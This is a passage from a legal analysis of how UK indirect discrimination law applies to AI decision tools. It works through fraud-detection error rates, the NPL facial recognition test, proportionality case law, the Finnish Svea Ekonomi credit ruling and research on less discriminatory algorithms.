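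American regulators did adopt a numerical threshold. Under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate for one group that is below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". If an employer hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female ones, the ratio is 60% and the employer needs to explain the hiring process. The threshold is only a rule of thumb. Under the same guidelines, smaller differences can still matter, and larger ones can rest on too few people to mean much. If there are ten applicants of each sex and the employer hires five men and three women, the ratio is also 60%, but chance could easily produce that result.

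The answer can depend on whether one counts successes or failures, which is a bigger difficulty for AI. In *Seymour-Smith*, the women's success rate was 89% of the men's, which passes the four-fifths rule. But 22.6% of men and 31.1% of women failed to qualify, so the men's failure rate was only 73% of the women's, which does not pass. Lord Nicholls left open whether courts should compare the people who qualify or those who don't.

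When the harm is rare, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule despite a large gap in error rates. The fraud tool leaves 95% of honest people alone in group A and 90% in group B. The ratio between those figures is about 95%, so the tool passes easily, even though honest people in B are twice as likely to have their money held up. If another tool wrongly flagged 1% of honest people in one group, it could wrongly flag 20% in the other and still pass on the same measure. The four-fifths rule is American and not part of British law, so a deployer in Britain gains little by announcing that its system meets it.

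### When the measures cannot all be equal

Some gaps in error rates follow mathematically from differences in how common fraud is. Suppose two new groups, C and D, have 10,000 people each, and fraud is twice as common in D. In each group, the tool catches 80% of the fraudsters, and half the people it flags are fraudsters.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 500 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 9,500 | 9,000 |
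| Fraudulent and flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Honest and flagged | 400 | 800 |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 4.2% | 8.9% |

An auditor who checked only precision and detection rates would find no difference between the groups, even though honest people in D are more than twice as likely to be flagged.

The general formula takes a few steps. Call the number of people in a group N and the true rate of fraud p. The tool correctly flags N × p × detection rate. If precision is 50%, there is one wrongful flag for every correct one, and if it is 80%, there is one for every four. In general there are (1 − precision)/precision wrongful flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of honest people flagged. Dividing this by the number of honest people, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate:

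FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × detection rate

Suppose the true rate is 5% in group C and 10% in group D, and in both groups the tool detects 80% of true cases and half its flags are wrong. The false positive rate is then 4.2% for group C (0.05/0.95 × 1 × 0.8) and 8.9% for group D (0.10/0.90 × 1 × 0.8). If the true rates differ, a tool that flags some people correctly and others wrongly cannot have the same precision, detection rate and false positive rate in both groups.

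Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) set out this relationship using COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk about twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer had replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. The formula shows how both could be right. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. If a score means the same probability in both groups, the average score must differ between the groups for innocent people, guilty people or both, unless the score predicts perfectly or the groups' true rates are equal.

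The deployer's choice of which measure to equalise affects who has grounds to complain. If the developers brought the false positive rate in group D down to 4.2% while still catching 80% of fraudsters, the tool would flag about 380 honest people there. Its precision in D would rise to 68%, so flags would then be less reliable in group C than in D.

None of this excuses the tool in the running example, because fraud is equally common in groups A and B. A deployer that relies on the formula needs good evidence of the true fraud rates, and figures for detected fraud may not provide it. Officials who investigated group D twice as often would have found more fraud there even if the groups were equally honest.

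### Which measure fits the law?

The court in *Essop* compared pass rates, which are selection rates, and did not require proof that the candidates who failed would have made good managers. On that precedent, a claimant could probably compare the share of everyone flagged, 8.75% in group A and 13.5% in group B. The question of who was honest could be left to the body to raise when it tries to justify the tool. This helps a claimant because the body always knows whom it flagged but seldom knows for certain who was innocent.

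The weakness of selection rates is that they can differ between groups even when a tool makes no mistakes. If 5% of group C and 10% of group D commit fraud, a perfect fraud detector would flag them at those rates. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that British law treats true differences between people as legitimate and that audits should separate them from a model's estimation errors, and they propose a measure for doing so. Their distinction matters, but after *Naeem* it is doubtful that a true difference can end the claim at the first stage. Whatever causes a group's higher rate is also a cause of the disadvantage, and the deployer can rely on it when justifying the tool.

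For most complaints about wrongful flags, the false positive rate comes closest to measuring the harm the claimant has suffered, and it compares people in similar circumstances. Precision is a worse fit because its pool contains only flagged people, so the disputed condition determines who is in it. Precision may be useful later, when a court asks whether officials could reasonably rely on the flags.

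The best measure depends on the decision. If a tool selects people for something they want, such as extra help with a claim, it harms the eligible people it misses, so an auditor should compare how many it misses in each group. Mishcon de Reya observes that each side in litigation typically picks the technique that suits its case, and that courts have sometimes misread the results. A claimant would benefit from explaining why her measure matches her loss before she presents the ratio.

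### Significance and size

Statisticians call a gap significant when chance alone would rarely produce one that large, usually less than one time in 20. A significant gap can still be small. If a tool wrongly flagged 5.0% of a million honest people in one group and 5.1% of a million in another, the gap would be about as unlikely to arise by chance as the gap in pass rates in *Essop*. But it would mean one extra wrongful flag per 1,000 honest people, and a court might well not call that a particular disadvantage.

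The opposite mistake is more common with small samples. The gap between groups A and B is far too large to be luck in a sample of 9,500 honest people. If the body had assessed only 100 people in the same proportions, it would have flagged about four honest people in A and two in B. The rates would be the same, but nobody could have distinguished the gap from chance.

A recent test of police software had this problem. In March 2026 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, published *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition*, a test of software that compares faces on live video with a police watchlist. The laboratory's scientists used footage from 2022 in which 401 volunteers, recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, each walked about ten times past cameras at real deployments in London and Cardiff. To count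 false alerts, they compared the footage with about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any match with a volunteer was a mistake.

| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers affected | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 5.02% | 1.76% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.67% | 0.59% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.83% | 0.20% | 0.10% | 0% |
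| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Under the laboratory's criteria, software is "equitable" unless it has a statistically significant gap that also matters to the people affected. To judge whether a gap matters, the laboratory used a College of Policing suggestion that false alerts should normally stay below 1 in 1,000. It scaled the rates down from a watchlist of 180,000 because real watchlists are much shorter. At threshold 50, the gap was statistically significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected false alert rate for Black women was 1 in 375, so the laboratory called the software not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the rate fell to about 1 in 3,700, so the laboratory called it equitable. At threshold 55, which some police deployments have used, the gap was not significant, so the laboratory called the software equitable with either watchlist.

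Science & Technology in Policing's web page *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* lists 50 among the thresholds considered but gives equality results only for 55 and 63. Someone who read only that page would not learn that the software had failed at 50.

The finding at 55 rests on false alerts for three people: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man. The group averages imply that the woman set off about five of the seven false alerts. Without her, the rate for Black women would have been zero. Two of the 111 Black volunteers had a false alert, and none of the 168 white volunteers did. By a standard calculation, the true share of people with at least one false alert in a test like this could be between about 0.2% and 6.4% for Black people, and between zero and 2.2% for white people. These ranges are consistent with both equal risks and a tenfold difference.

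Suppose that 1% of white people and 2% of Black people would have a false alert. With 168 and 111 volunteers, a test would find this twofold gap significant about one time in ten at best. To raise this chance, known as the test's power, to four in five, the laboratory would need roughly 2,300 people in each group. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that there were too few alerts at 55 to reveal differences between groups. Calling that result "equitable" is therefore misleading, and "inconclusive" would be more accurate.

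The results at lower thresholds make a real gap at 55 more likely. Black women had the highest rate at every threshold in the table. At 40, where errors were common enough to compare, the rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women, a difference that chance would produce less than one time in 1,000. Raising the threshold makes mistakes rarer for everyone. With a watchlist of 18,000, the estimated rate for Black women falls from 1 in 375 at threshold 50 to about 1 in 1,200 at 55. But there is no obvious reason why a higher threshold should also make the groups' rates equal.

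A claimant stopped at threshold 55 could put this pattern before the court. The EHRC accepts that numbers may be too small for a statistically significant comparison, and suggests that the court may then want expert evidence on whether there is any disadvantage. The police could respond that a watchlist's demographic make-up affects who gets false alerts, and that the laboratory's watchlist was evenly balanced by sex and ethnic group, while theirs may not be. The gap on the street could therefore be narrower or wider than in the test.

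## What makes a disadvantage proportionate to a legitimate aim?

Even if an honest woman in group B shows that the fraud tool puts her group at a particular disadvantage and delayed her payment, the public body can still win by proving that using the tool is "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Section 19 does not define that phrase, so its meaning comes from case law. Courts now usually ask whether the aim is legitimate, whether the practice is rationally connected to it, whether the practice goes no further than is reasonably necessary, and whether its harm is proportionate to its benefit. A practice that fails any of these steps is unlawful.

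### Where the steps come from

In *R (Elias) v Secretary of State for Defence* (2006), the Court of Appeal built on the *Bilka* test, which requires a real need met by appropriate and necessary means. A compensation scheme for British civilians interned by Japan in the Second World War paid only people born in the UK or with a parent or grandparent born there. This excluded Mrs Elias, a British subject born in Hong Kong. The court held that this was indirect race discrimination and that the government had not justified it. Lord Justice Mummery asked whether the objective was important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right, whether the measure was rationally connected to that objective, and whether the means were no more than necessary. He also said that the court must weigh the need against the seriousness of the harm to the disadvantaged group.

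That weighing became a separate step in the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had ordered the British financial sector to stop dealing with an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme, and the court set the order aside by five votes to four. Lord Reed was in the minority, but later judges have relied on his account of proportionality. He added a fourth question, which was whether the harm to people's rights is disproportionate to the measure's likely benefit.

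*Bank Mellat* was not an Equality Act case, but Lady Hale applied its fourth question to the Act two years later, in *Akerman-Livingstone v Aster Communities Limited* (2015). She explained that a good aim may not justify a measure even when that measure is the only way to achieve it. The tenant relied on section 15, which protects disabled people from unfavourable treatment because of something arising from their disability. Section 15 uses the same words about proportionate means as section 19.

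The differences between these formulations could matter to a deployer. Read literally, *Elias* would exclude most commercial aims, since a shop's wish for shorter queues is hardly important enough to limit a fundamental right. But in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a real business need can be enough in an indirect discrimination case. *Homer* also requires a measure to be "reasonably" necessary, which is looser than "no more than necessary". It treats the weighing of harm as part of the general assessment, while *Akerman-Livingstone* makes it a separate final step. A deployer that proves it had no less harmful way to catch fraud would therefore pass a test that stopped at necessity, but could still fail the four-step test.

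### Mr Homer's law degree

Mr Homer left the police in 1995, aged 51, and became a legal adviser for the Police National Legal Database, which advises police forces. He had no law degree, but his experience and police exams were enough for the post. The organisation later had trouble recruiting. In 2005 it introduced a new career structure with three thresholds above the starting grade and required a law degree for the third.

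In 2006 Mr Homer passed the first two thresholds. He met every other condition for the third. The business director supported his application but felt bound by the rules to refuse it. He was 62 and expected to retire at 65, in February 2009. A part-time degree would have taken at least four years, so Mr Homer could not have graduated before the summer of 2010.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal and the Court of Appeal thought that his approaching retirement, rather than his age, had put him at a disadvantage. Lady Hale answered that, by their reasoning, a job requirement to have a beard would disadvantage only people who cannot grow beards, not women. So his disadvantage did relate to his age, and the employer had to justify it.

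In *Homer*, nobody disputed the aim of recruiting and keeping staff of the right calibre, but Lady Hale distinguished recruiting from keeping, and new staff from existing staff. The prospect of a top grade for graduates might attract applicants and persuade recent recruits to stay. It is much less obvious how refusing that grade to an experienced adviser would help to keep him. The employment tribunal had also wrongly treated "appropriate", "necessary" and "proportionate" as interchangeable. For example, a pay scale that rises with age, whatever a worker's experience, is not an appropriate way to reward experience. Other rules do serve their aim but go further than they reasonably need to.

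The tribunal had also not compared the rule's impact with the importance of the aim. The impact was moderate. The employer had not sacked or downgraded Mr Homer, but he missed out on higher pay and, probably more important, a larger pension based on his final salary. Lady Hale thought it relevant to ask whether the employer could have exempted staff already in post. An exception for Mr Homer alone would not have been enough, because any exception had to cover everyone the rule harmed. The court sent the case back to the tribunal, which found that the employer had not justified its actions, according to the employment law service Brightmine.

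This means the public body cannot defend the fraud tool by quickly paying the woman who complained and changing nothing else. It should also expect a court to split its aim into parts. "Protecting public money" covers both finding fraudulent claims and preventing payment before anyone has checked the claim. The flag serves the first purpose and the automatic hold on payment serves the second, so each needs its own defence.

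### When the aim is to save money

Catching benefit fraud is a legitimate aim. Cases are harder when the deployer mainly wanted to spend less. The Court of Appeal considered the role of cost in *Heskett v Secretary of State for Justice* (2020). Mr Heskett was a probation officer whose employer, an agency of the Ministry of Justice, slowed pay progression after the government cut public spending. According to *Cost plus* (Curtis, 2020), he would now need 23 years to reach the top of his pay band instead of eight or nine. The change affected staff under 50 most, because more of the older staff had already moved up the pay scale under the faster system.

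Mr Heskett lost, although the Court of Appeal agreed that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely by its wish to avoid extra cost. Lewis Silkin's *Counting the cost* gives the example of an employer that pays part-timers a lower hourly rate because it is cheaper. Lawyers had called this older rule "cost plus", because cost counts only alongside some other reason. Lord Justice Underhill accepted the rule but disliked the label, and preferred to ask how one could fairly describe the employer's aim as a whole. In a passage that the law firm Pinsent Masons quotes, he held that an employer's need to cut spending "in order to balance its books" can be a legitimate aim.

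The distinction between cutting costs and living within one's means is thin, since almost any organisation can describe a saving as the latter. A case note in the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings 961-972* (2021) predicts that claimants will find it harder to argue that an employer acted only to save costs. But the employer in *Heskett* still had to show that its policy was proportionate, and it succeeded partly because the policy was a temporary response to a budget set by others. The tribunal thought the resulting inequalities could not be justified in the long term.

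The EU court was stricter in January 2021, in a case about a Polish hospital that paid an allowance only to disabled workers who handed in their disability certificates after a certain date. The hospital wanted more of its staff to register as disabled so that it could pay less into a state fund. The court indicated that saving money would not be enough to justify excluding workers who had registered earlier. Like *WABE*, the ruling does not bind British courts.

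If the body chose the fraud tool only because software costs less than officials, it has no legitimate aim. Preventing payments to people who are not entitled to them may be a legitimate aim, although it also saves money. The Court of Appeal similarly held in *Woodcock v Cumbria Primary Care Trust* (2012) that dismissing a redundant employee is still a legitimate aim even though it saves the employer his wages. The body might also argue that it has too few officials to read 10,000 files. *Heskett* supports that argument if the budget is fixed. It gives less support to a company that sets its own budget, or to a public body that defends a permanent system as a stopgap.

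### What an accurate model proves

A deployer will probably argue early on that its model is accurate. Accuracy bears on whether the tool is rationally connected to its aim, but even on that point the figure needs careful reading. Of the 10,000 people it assesses, the fraud tool correctly flags 400 fraudsters and leaves 8,930 honest people alone, so it is 93.3% accurate. But a tool that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate, because 95% of claimants are honest.

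The tool flags 970 people, of whom 400 are fraudsters. Officials picking 970 people at random would have found about 49, so the flags help them find fraud. The connection is weaker in group B, where a flag is about six times as likely as a random pick to identify a fraudster, compared with nine times in group A. It is strong enough in both groups to pass this step.

Some AI systems might fail at this step. In the Discrimination Law Association's *Briefings*, the barristers Robin Allen and Dee Masters discuss video interview software from the American company HireVue, which at the time analysed candidates' faces and voices. They accept that an employer could have a legitimate aim in using such software, such as recruiting remotely during a pandemic. But they cite the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, which found no scientific evidence that facial features, tone of voice or speech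 patterns reveal how competent a worker is. HireVue replied to such criticism that its models included only factors validated as predictors of job performance. If AI Now was right about a particular system, an employer using it would lose at this step, even if it had saved many hours of interviewing.

Rational connection also covers the choice of whom to target. The majority in *Bank Mellat* accepted that any bank with international business might end up helping Iran's nuclear programme, but found it arbitrary and irrational for the Treasury to act against this bank and leave comparable ones alone without explaining why. A public body that ran its fraud tool in only one region would face the same objection if fraud was just as common elsewhere.

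A good accuracy result does not establish necessity or balance. The tool would find 400 fraudsters among 970 flagged claims whether officials froze the payments or paid everyone first and investigated afterwards. Accuracy measures describe only the flag, but the woman in group B is complaining about the delay that followed. These measures also cannot show whether another model or setting would have caught as much fraud with less harm, or how much a week without money matters to someone who has done nothing wrong.

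### The court decides for itself

In unfair dismissal cases, a tribunal asks whether the employer's decision fell within the range of responses open to a reasonable employer, so it may uphold a dismissal it would not have chosen itself. In *Hardys and Hansons Plc v Lax* (2005), a brewery had refused to let Mrs Lax share her full-time job when she returned from maternity leave. It wanted the same latitude, but the Court of Appeal rejected its argument. Lord Justice Pill accepted that "necessary" means "reasonably necessary", but said this gave the employer no margin of discretion. Daniel Barnett Employment Law's *Justification of Indirect Discrimination* (2005) quotes the ruling that the tribunal has to make "its own judgment, upon a fair and detailed analysis".

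The UK Supreme Court corrected a judge on the same point in *Akerman-Livingstone*. The tenant, who had a severe stress disorder after being abused by his parents as a child, lived in a temporary flat. He turned down several homes, some in towns he associated with the abuse. When he also declined one in his own street, his landlord asked the court to evict him. The county court judge thought the landlord had behaved entirely reasonably and granted the order without a full trial. Lady Hale said she could easily understand why, but that the judge should have assessed proportionality himself instead of approaching the case as if he were reviewing an official's decision. The tenant still lost, because later events had made his eviction inevitable.

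So the public body cannot rely on sensible departments elsewhere using the same product, or on its managers having followed the supplier's advice. A court would ask why officials must delay a payment as soon as the tool flags it. A short delay may be reasonably necessary if fraudsters usually disappear with the money, but it may not be if the body can recover most overpayments from later benefits.

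A government department may ask the courts for more latitude than a private business would. The four dissenting judges in *Bank Mellat* gave the Treasury wide latitude on a question of nuclear proliferation. The Discrimination Law Association reports that in 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected a challenge to the higher state pension age for women after asking only whether the legislation was manifestly without reasonable foundation. But that was a human rights challenge to Acts of Parliament on national economic policy, and a department's choice of fraud software has no comparable standing. Judges will probably give weight to officials' views on how fraud works but assess the harm themselves.

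### How much harm does a wrong flag do?

The balance depends on the severity of the harm as well as its frequency, and a false positive rate measures only frequency. Suppose the body raises the threshold and halves the number of honest claimants flagged, from 570 to 285, but fewer staff now work on these cases, so clearing each claimant takes three weeks instead of one. An audit of error rates would record a big improvement, even though the total time honest claimants spend waiting has risen from 570 weeks to 855.

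In *Lax*, the Court of Appeal held that the more serious the unequal impact, the more cogent the justification must be. If a wrong flag meant only that an official read the file while the payment went ahead, the body could probably justify a twofold gap in flags without much trouble. The same gap may be unlawful if the tool stops people's income. Delays also do more harm to claimants without savings, who may miss the rent by the second week. If people in group B have less saved, an equally long delay hurts them more, and the real gap between the groups is wider than the twofold gap in flags.

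It is less clear whose harm counts. The system flags 190 honest people in group B, 95 more than it would at group A's rate. *Homer* compares the importance of the aim with the impact on "the affected group", which suggests weighing the harm to all 190. *Lax* refers to discriminatory effects, and the body might argue that this means only the extra 95. Counting all 190 fits better with *Essop*, under which all of them could claim. The 380 honest people flagged in group A probably belong in this comparison only if they bring their own claims under section 19A, although a court would find it hard to ignore them when deciding whether the whole practice is reasonable.

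Under Lord Reed's version of the test, the importance of the aim counts only to the extent that the measure helps to achieve it. If an average fraudulent payment is £600, the 400 frauds that the tool catches are worth £240,000. But if officials' ordinary checks would have caught 150 of them anyway, the tool catches only 250 extra frauds, worth £150,000. Judges should weigh this amount against the harm, and the national cost of benefit fraud is mostly irrelevant. They have no formula for comparing £150,000 with 190 delayed payments, so this balancing is the hardest step of the test to predict.

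### Reasons and evidence produced later

Suppose the body bought the tool to process claims faster, and first mentioned fraud when its lawyers replied to the discrimination claim. In *Seldon v Clarkson Wright and Jakes*, which the UK Supreme Court heard alongside *Homer*, the court accepted that an employer can rely on an aim it had not thought of when it adopted a rule. A tribunal may look at such aims with particular care. Allowing them suits a test that does not depend on intention, and a company with a good reason for its practice should not lose because nobody wrote it down.

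A public authority is in a weaker position if its justification in court differs from the one it gave earlier. In *Bank Mellat*, one of the majority's two difficulties with the Treasury's order was that the Treasury's lawyers relied on a justification that ministers had not given Parliament and that was partly inconsistent with what they had said there. The dissenters did not think this was decisive. The ruling may not carry over to a fraud tool, because the order needed Parliament's approval and such a tool normally does not. But a court would at least be suspicious if the authority had told the public that the tool was meant to speed up its work and then told the judge that it was meant to catch fraud.

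No matter when the body came up with its reasons, it has to back them with facts. Lord Sumption described this task in *Bank Mellat* as "an exacting analysis of the factual evidence" (quoted in the UK Human Rights Blog's *An ABC on proportionality*, 2013). For the fraud tool, useful evidence would include how much fraud officials caught before and after they introduced it, how well it works for each group, how long payments are held, and how much money the body loses when it pays before checking. A supplier's brochure would not contain most of this evidence. If the body never kept records of wrong flags, it will struggle to show that their harm is modest.

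Allen and Masters suspect that a business will find it hard to justify a system whose workings it cannot explain. This seems too strong as a claim about rational connection, because a well-designed trial can show that an opaque model finds fraud, much as a trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows why. Opacity is a bigger problem for the argument on necessity. If the body does not know which inputs produce the gap between groups A and B, it can hardly say whether it needs those inputs.

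### The Finnish credit score

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the finance company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. When he asked why, the company first said that it did not have to give a reason, and then that it had relied on a credit score from an outside firm. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, the man had no payment defaults in the company's own records or in the register of defaults, so the system scored him by his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. It awarded fewer points to groups in which poor credit records were more common. Men therefore scored lower than women, and Finnish speakers lower than Swedish speakers.

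Svea Ekonomi did not ask the applicant about his income or finances. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or if his first language had been Swedish.

Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year and took the case to the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal. Svea Ekonomi defended itself on economic grounds, according to a statement from the ombudsman published by Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. In 2018 the tribunal found multiple discrimination, ordered the company to stop, and set a €100,000 fine that it would have to pay if it did not change its policy within six months. Svea Ekonomi objected that no outside body should define its lending criteria. It said it would appeal but never did. In a separate case, Finland's Data Protection Ombudsman later ordered the company to change how it processed creditworthiness data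 and to explain the logic of its automated decision to the person who had complained, according to the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*.

The tribunal objected to the company's means, not its aim. Lenders could still use software to assess whether customers were likely to repay. They could even calculate a score from population statistics, but they could not refuse someone on that score alone, without information about the person's own credit history. The tribunal saw no connection between where the man lived and his ability to repay. The score's use of sex did reflect a real statistical pattern, since men in Finland defaulted more often than women. The tribunal still rejected the score because the pattern was weak evidence about a man who had never missed a payment.

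A British court would probably reach the same result without considering proportionality. The model used sex as an input and gave men fewer points because they were men. If someone was refused a loan as a result, that would be direct discrimination, which the lender could not justify as proportionate. Sargeant and Magnusson stress that a true difference in risk is no defence to direct discrimination, and give the example of insurers, who could use sex to set premiums until a European Court of Justice ruling stopped them in 2012. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* (2021) also describes the Finnish decision as one of direct discrimination.

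In Britain, the lender could try to justify using age as an input. Mother tongue is not itself a protected characteristic, but it can be so closely tied to ethnic or national origin that a claimant might argue direct or indirect race discrimination. Using place of residence would matter only if it put a protected group at a disadvantage. If the lender removed sex and language from the model and the remaining inputs still produced lower scores for an ethnic minority, it would have to justify the score step by step, and would need a good reason for not asking applicants what they earn.

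## When does a less discriminatory alternative defeat the justification?

Svea Ekonomi could have asked applicants what they earned, which made its credit score hard to defend. A claimant could challenge the fraud tool similarly by pointing to another model, setting or process that would catch fraud while harming fewer honest people in group B. Section 19 doesn't mention less discriminatory alternatives, but they matter because a practice must be reasonably necessary, and a public body hardly needs a tool if something fairer would work as well at the same cost. Most alternatives cost more or catch less fraud, so the court has to decide how much extra expense or missed fraud the body should accept.

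### How good does the alternative have to be?

An alternative can defeat the justification even if it is somewhat less effective. In *Bank Mellat*, Lord Reed asked whether a less intrusive measure was available that would not unacceptably compromise the aim, which implies that some loss is acceptable. He also warned that a judge can nearly always think of a slightly less restrictive measure. The public body would therefore not lose just because another model flagged one fewer honest person in group B.

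An alternative also affects the final step, when the court weighs harm against benefit. Suppose the tool catches 400 frauds and the claimant proposes a method that would catch 350. Because the body could catch 350 without the tool, it has to show that catching another 50 is worth the extra harm.

In *Naeem*, the UK Supreme Court agreed that a tribunal must consider alternatives that are obvious or that someone suggests. The Prison Service had defended its long pay scale as part of an orderly move to a shorter one. The Employment Appeal Tribunal had suggested ways to help the Muslim chaplains sooner, such as backdating their service or holding back rises at the top of the scale. But whether these would have worked was a question of fact, and if the original hearing had not fully explored it, it was too late to do so on appeal. So a claimant should propose specific alternatives at trial, even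 though the body has to justify its practice.

Lady Hale added that if part of an employer's aim is to move to a fairer system, the court must ask whether it could have reduced the disadvantage faster. A deployer that admits its model is flawed and asks for time to build a better one should expect the same question.

Section 19 does not require a deployer to have searched for alternatives, so one that never looked can still win if there was nothing better. Even a long search may not protect a deployer that missed an obvious alternative. Acas nevertheless advises employers always to check whether they could achieve their aim in a less discriminatory way. A deployer that has not checked will have little evidence to offer when a claimant suggests an alternative.

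### Why equally accurate models can treat groups differently

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that a fairer model usually doesn't have to be less accurate, because developers can nearly always build several models that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity.

A less discriminatory model can be just as accurate because accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of whom they affect. The fraud tool makes 670 mistakes. It misses 100 frauds and flags 570 honest people, 380 in group A and 190 in group B. Suppose another model catches the same 400 frauds and also flags 570 honest people, but 456 of them are in A and 114 in B. Both models are 93.3% accurate, but the second has a false positive rate of 6% in both groups.

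Models differ like this partly by chance. A developer usually trains a model on a random part of the data and starts training from a random number, called a seed. Changing either one, or adding or dropping an input, produces a slightly different model. A developer who compares these models only on accuracy has no reason to pick the one with the smallest gap in error rates between groups.

In the example, the new model delays payments to 76 fewer honest people in B but 76 more in A. One of the 76 in A might complain that the body chose the new model for racial reasons. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a shorter version of the same article, answers the American form of this objection. It argues that a developer who compares models makes no decision about any individual that depends on race. British courts have not ruled on the point, but they would probably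 accept this answer, since section 19 already gives organisations a reason to replace neutral rules that disadvantage a group.

### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues conclude that American law should require companies to search for less discriminatory algorithms before using a model in employment, housing or credit. In the usual American procedure, the company shows a business need for its practice, and the claimant must then identify a less discriminatory alternative. Claimants seldom have the data, money or expertise to build an alternative model, while developers test many versions anyway. Black and colleagues would therefore make a reasonable search part of the company's defence.

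To meet this duty, a company would have to collect or infer its applicants' demographic details, measure disparities before and after launch, search for better models, and have a process for adopting one. It would also have to record why it stopped searching. Black and colleagues would expect more effort when the disparity is more severe, and would not accept money already spent on a flawed model as an excuse.

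The search for less discriminatory models has had one well-documented trial, at Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart let an independent monitor examine its model, and the monitor found that the model approved Black applicants less often than white ones. The monitor then tried every subset of the model's inputs, adjusted the training settings, and found several models with smaller disparities. It treated a model as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's score. Upstart declined to adopt this approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The process took most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

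The monitor's standard is persuasive, because a company that cannot tell whether a new model is worse will struggle to show that it needs the old one. But over hundreds of thousands of loans, a difference too small to detect in a test could still cost a lender a lot of money. In Britain a judge would decide how much loss was acceptable, without deferring to Upstart or the monitor.

The proposal would change less in Britain, where the defendant already has to prove the whole justification. But it would make failing to search for a less discriminatory alternative a ground for losing the case. Under section 19 as it stands, that failure is only a gap in the defendant's evidence.

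### What a search can find, and when it can stop

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that a claimant can almost always produce a model that looks better on past data. They imagine a rule that selects the right people in the developer's old records and everyone who has applied since. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and treats all groups equally on the new data, but no lender could use it. They therefore define a less discriminatory alternative by how a model can reasonably be expected to perform on people it has not yet assessed. A court would need expert evidence on this, especially if the claimant's model is much more complex than the deployer's.

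Two models may also look identical before launch, with only later data showing that one has a smaller gap. Laufer and colleagues doubt that a company did anything wrong by choosing the other model, although the new data may be a good reason to switch. Under section 19, what was reasonably necessary at the time should depend partly on what the body could have known. Its justification would weaken once its own audits had shown the gap.

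A company might also object that nobody can find the least discriminatory model. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a practical amount of time. But they also prove that a developer with full information about the population could efficiently find a model that is almost as good. Real developers have only samples, so this result does not guarantee that they will succeed, but it undermines the claim that searching is pointless.

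The gains in their experiments were modest. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model, sampled up to 100 at a time, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups, and tested it on fresh data. On American census data, this reduced the gap in selection rates by between 0.6 and 4.5 percentage points compared with an average version. Some models also became slightly more useful, while others became less useful. On a smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, there was no significant improvement. So although a fairer model almost always exists, a developer may not be able to find one that is fairer by a worthwhile amount.

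The experiments also give a reason not to punish companies for every model they reject. When the census models were random forests, which combine many decision trees, the one that looked fairest during the search was the fairest on fresh data only 30% to 37% of the time. A careful developer would therefore often have rejected the model that turned out to be fairest.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, ask when a developer can reasonably stop searching for a fairer model. After 99 models from the same random process, the chance that the next will be the fairest so far is 1 in 100. Their method calculates an upper limit on the expected benefit of one more model, and the developer stops when that limit is worth less than the cost of training the model. In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the gap between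 groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy mostly varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one was expected to improve the result by only hundredths of a percent.

Training some four million models also cost only about $165. But each model learned from at most 3,000 records, and commercial lenders may have millions, which makes training more expensive and may leave less variation between models to exploit. A certificate that a search was sufficient covers only the process the developer repeated. The public body could prove that retraining its tool 1,000 more times would not help, and still lose because it had never considered using better records or paying people while it checked their claims.

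All this research measures gaps in selection rates, which are a poor measure of wrongful flags. The fraud tool flags 13.5% of group B. If it stopped catching the 80 fraudsters in that group, the rate would fall to 9.5%, close to group A's 8.75%, but just as many honest people would be flagged. The body should search for models that reduce the harm the claimant actually suffered.

### A higher threshold for everyone

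Raising the threshold is usually the quickest change a deployer can make because it needs no new model. The table shows the current setting and two higher ones.

| | Current | Higher | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 500 | 400 | 350 | 300 |
| Honest people flagged in A | 380 (5%) | 228 (3%) | 152 (2%) |
| Honest people flagged in B | 190 (10%) | 95 (5%) | 76 (4%) |
| All honest people flagged | 570 | 323 | 228 |
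| Precision | 41% | 52% | 57% |

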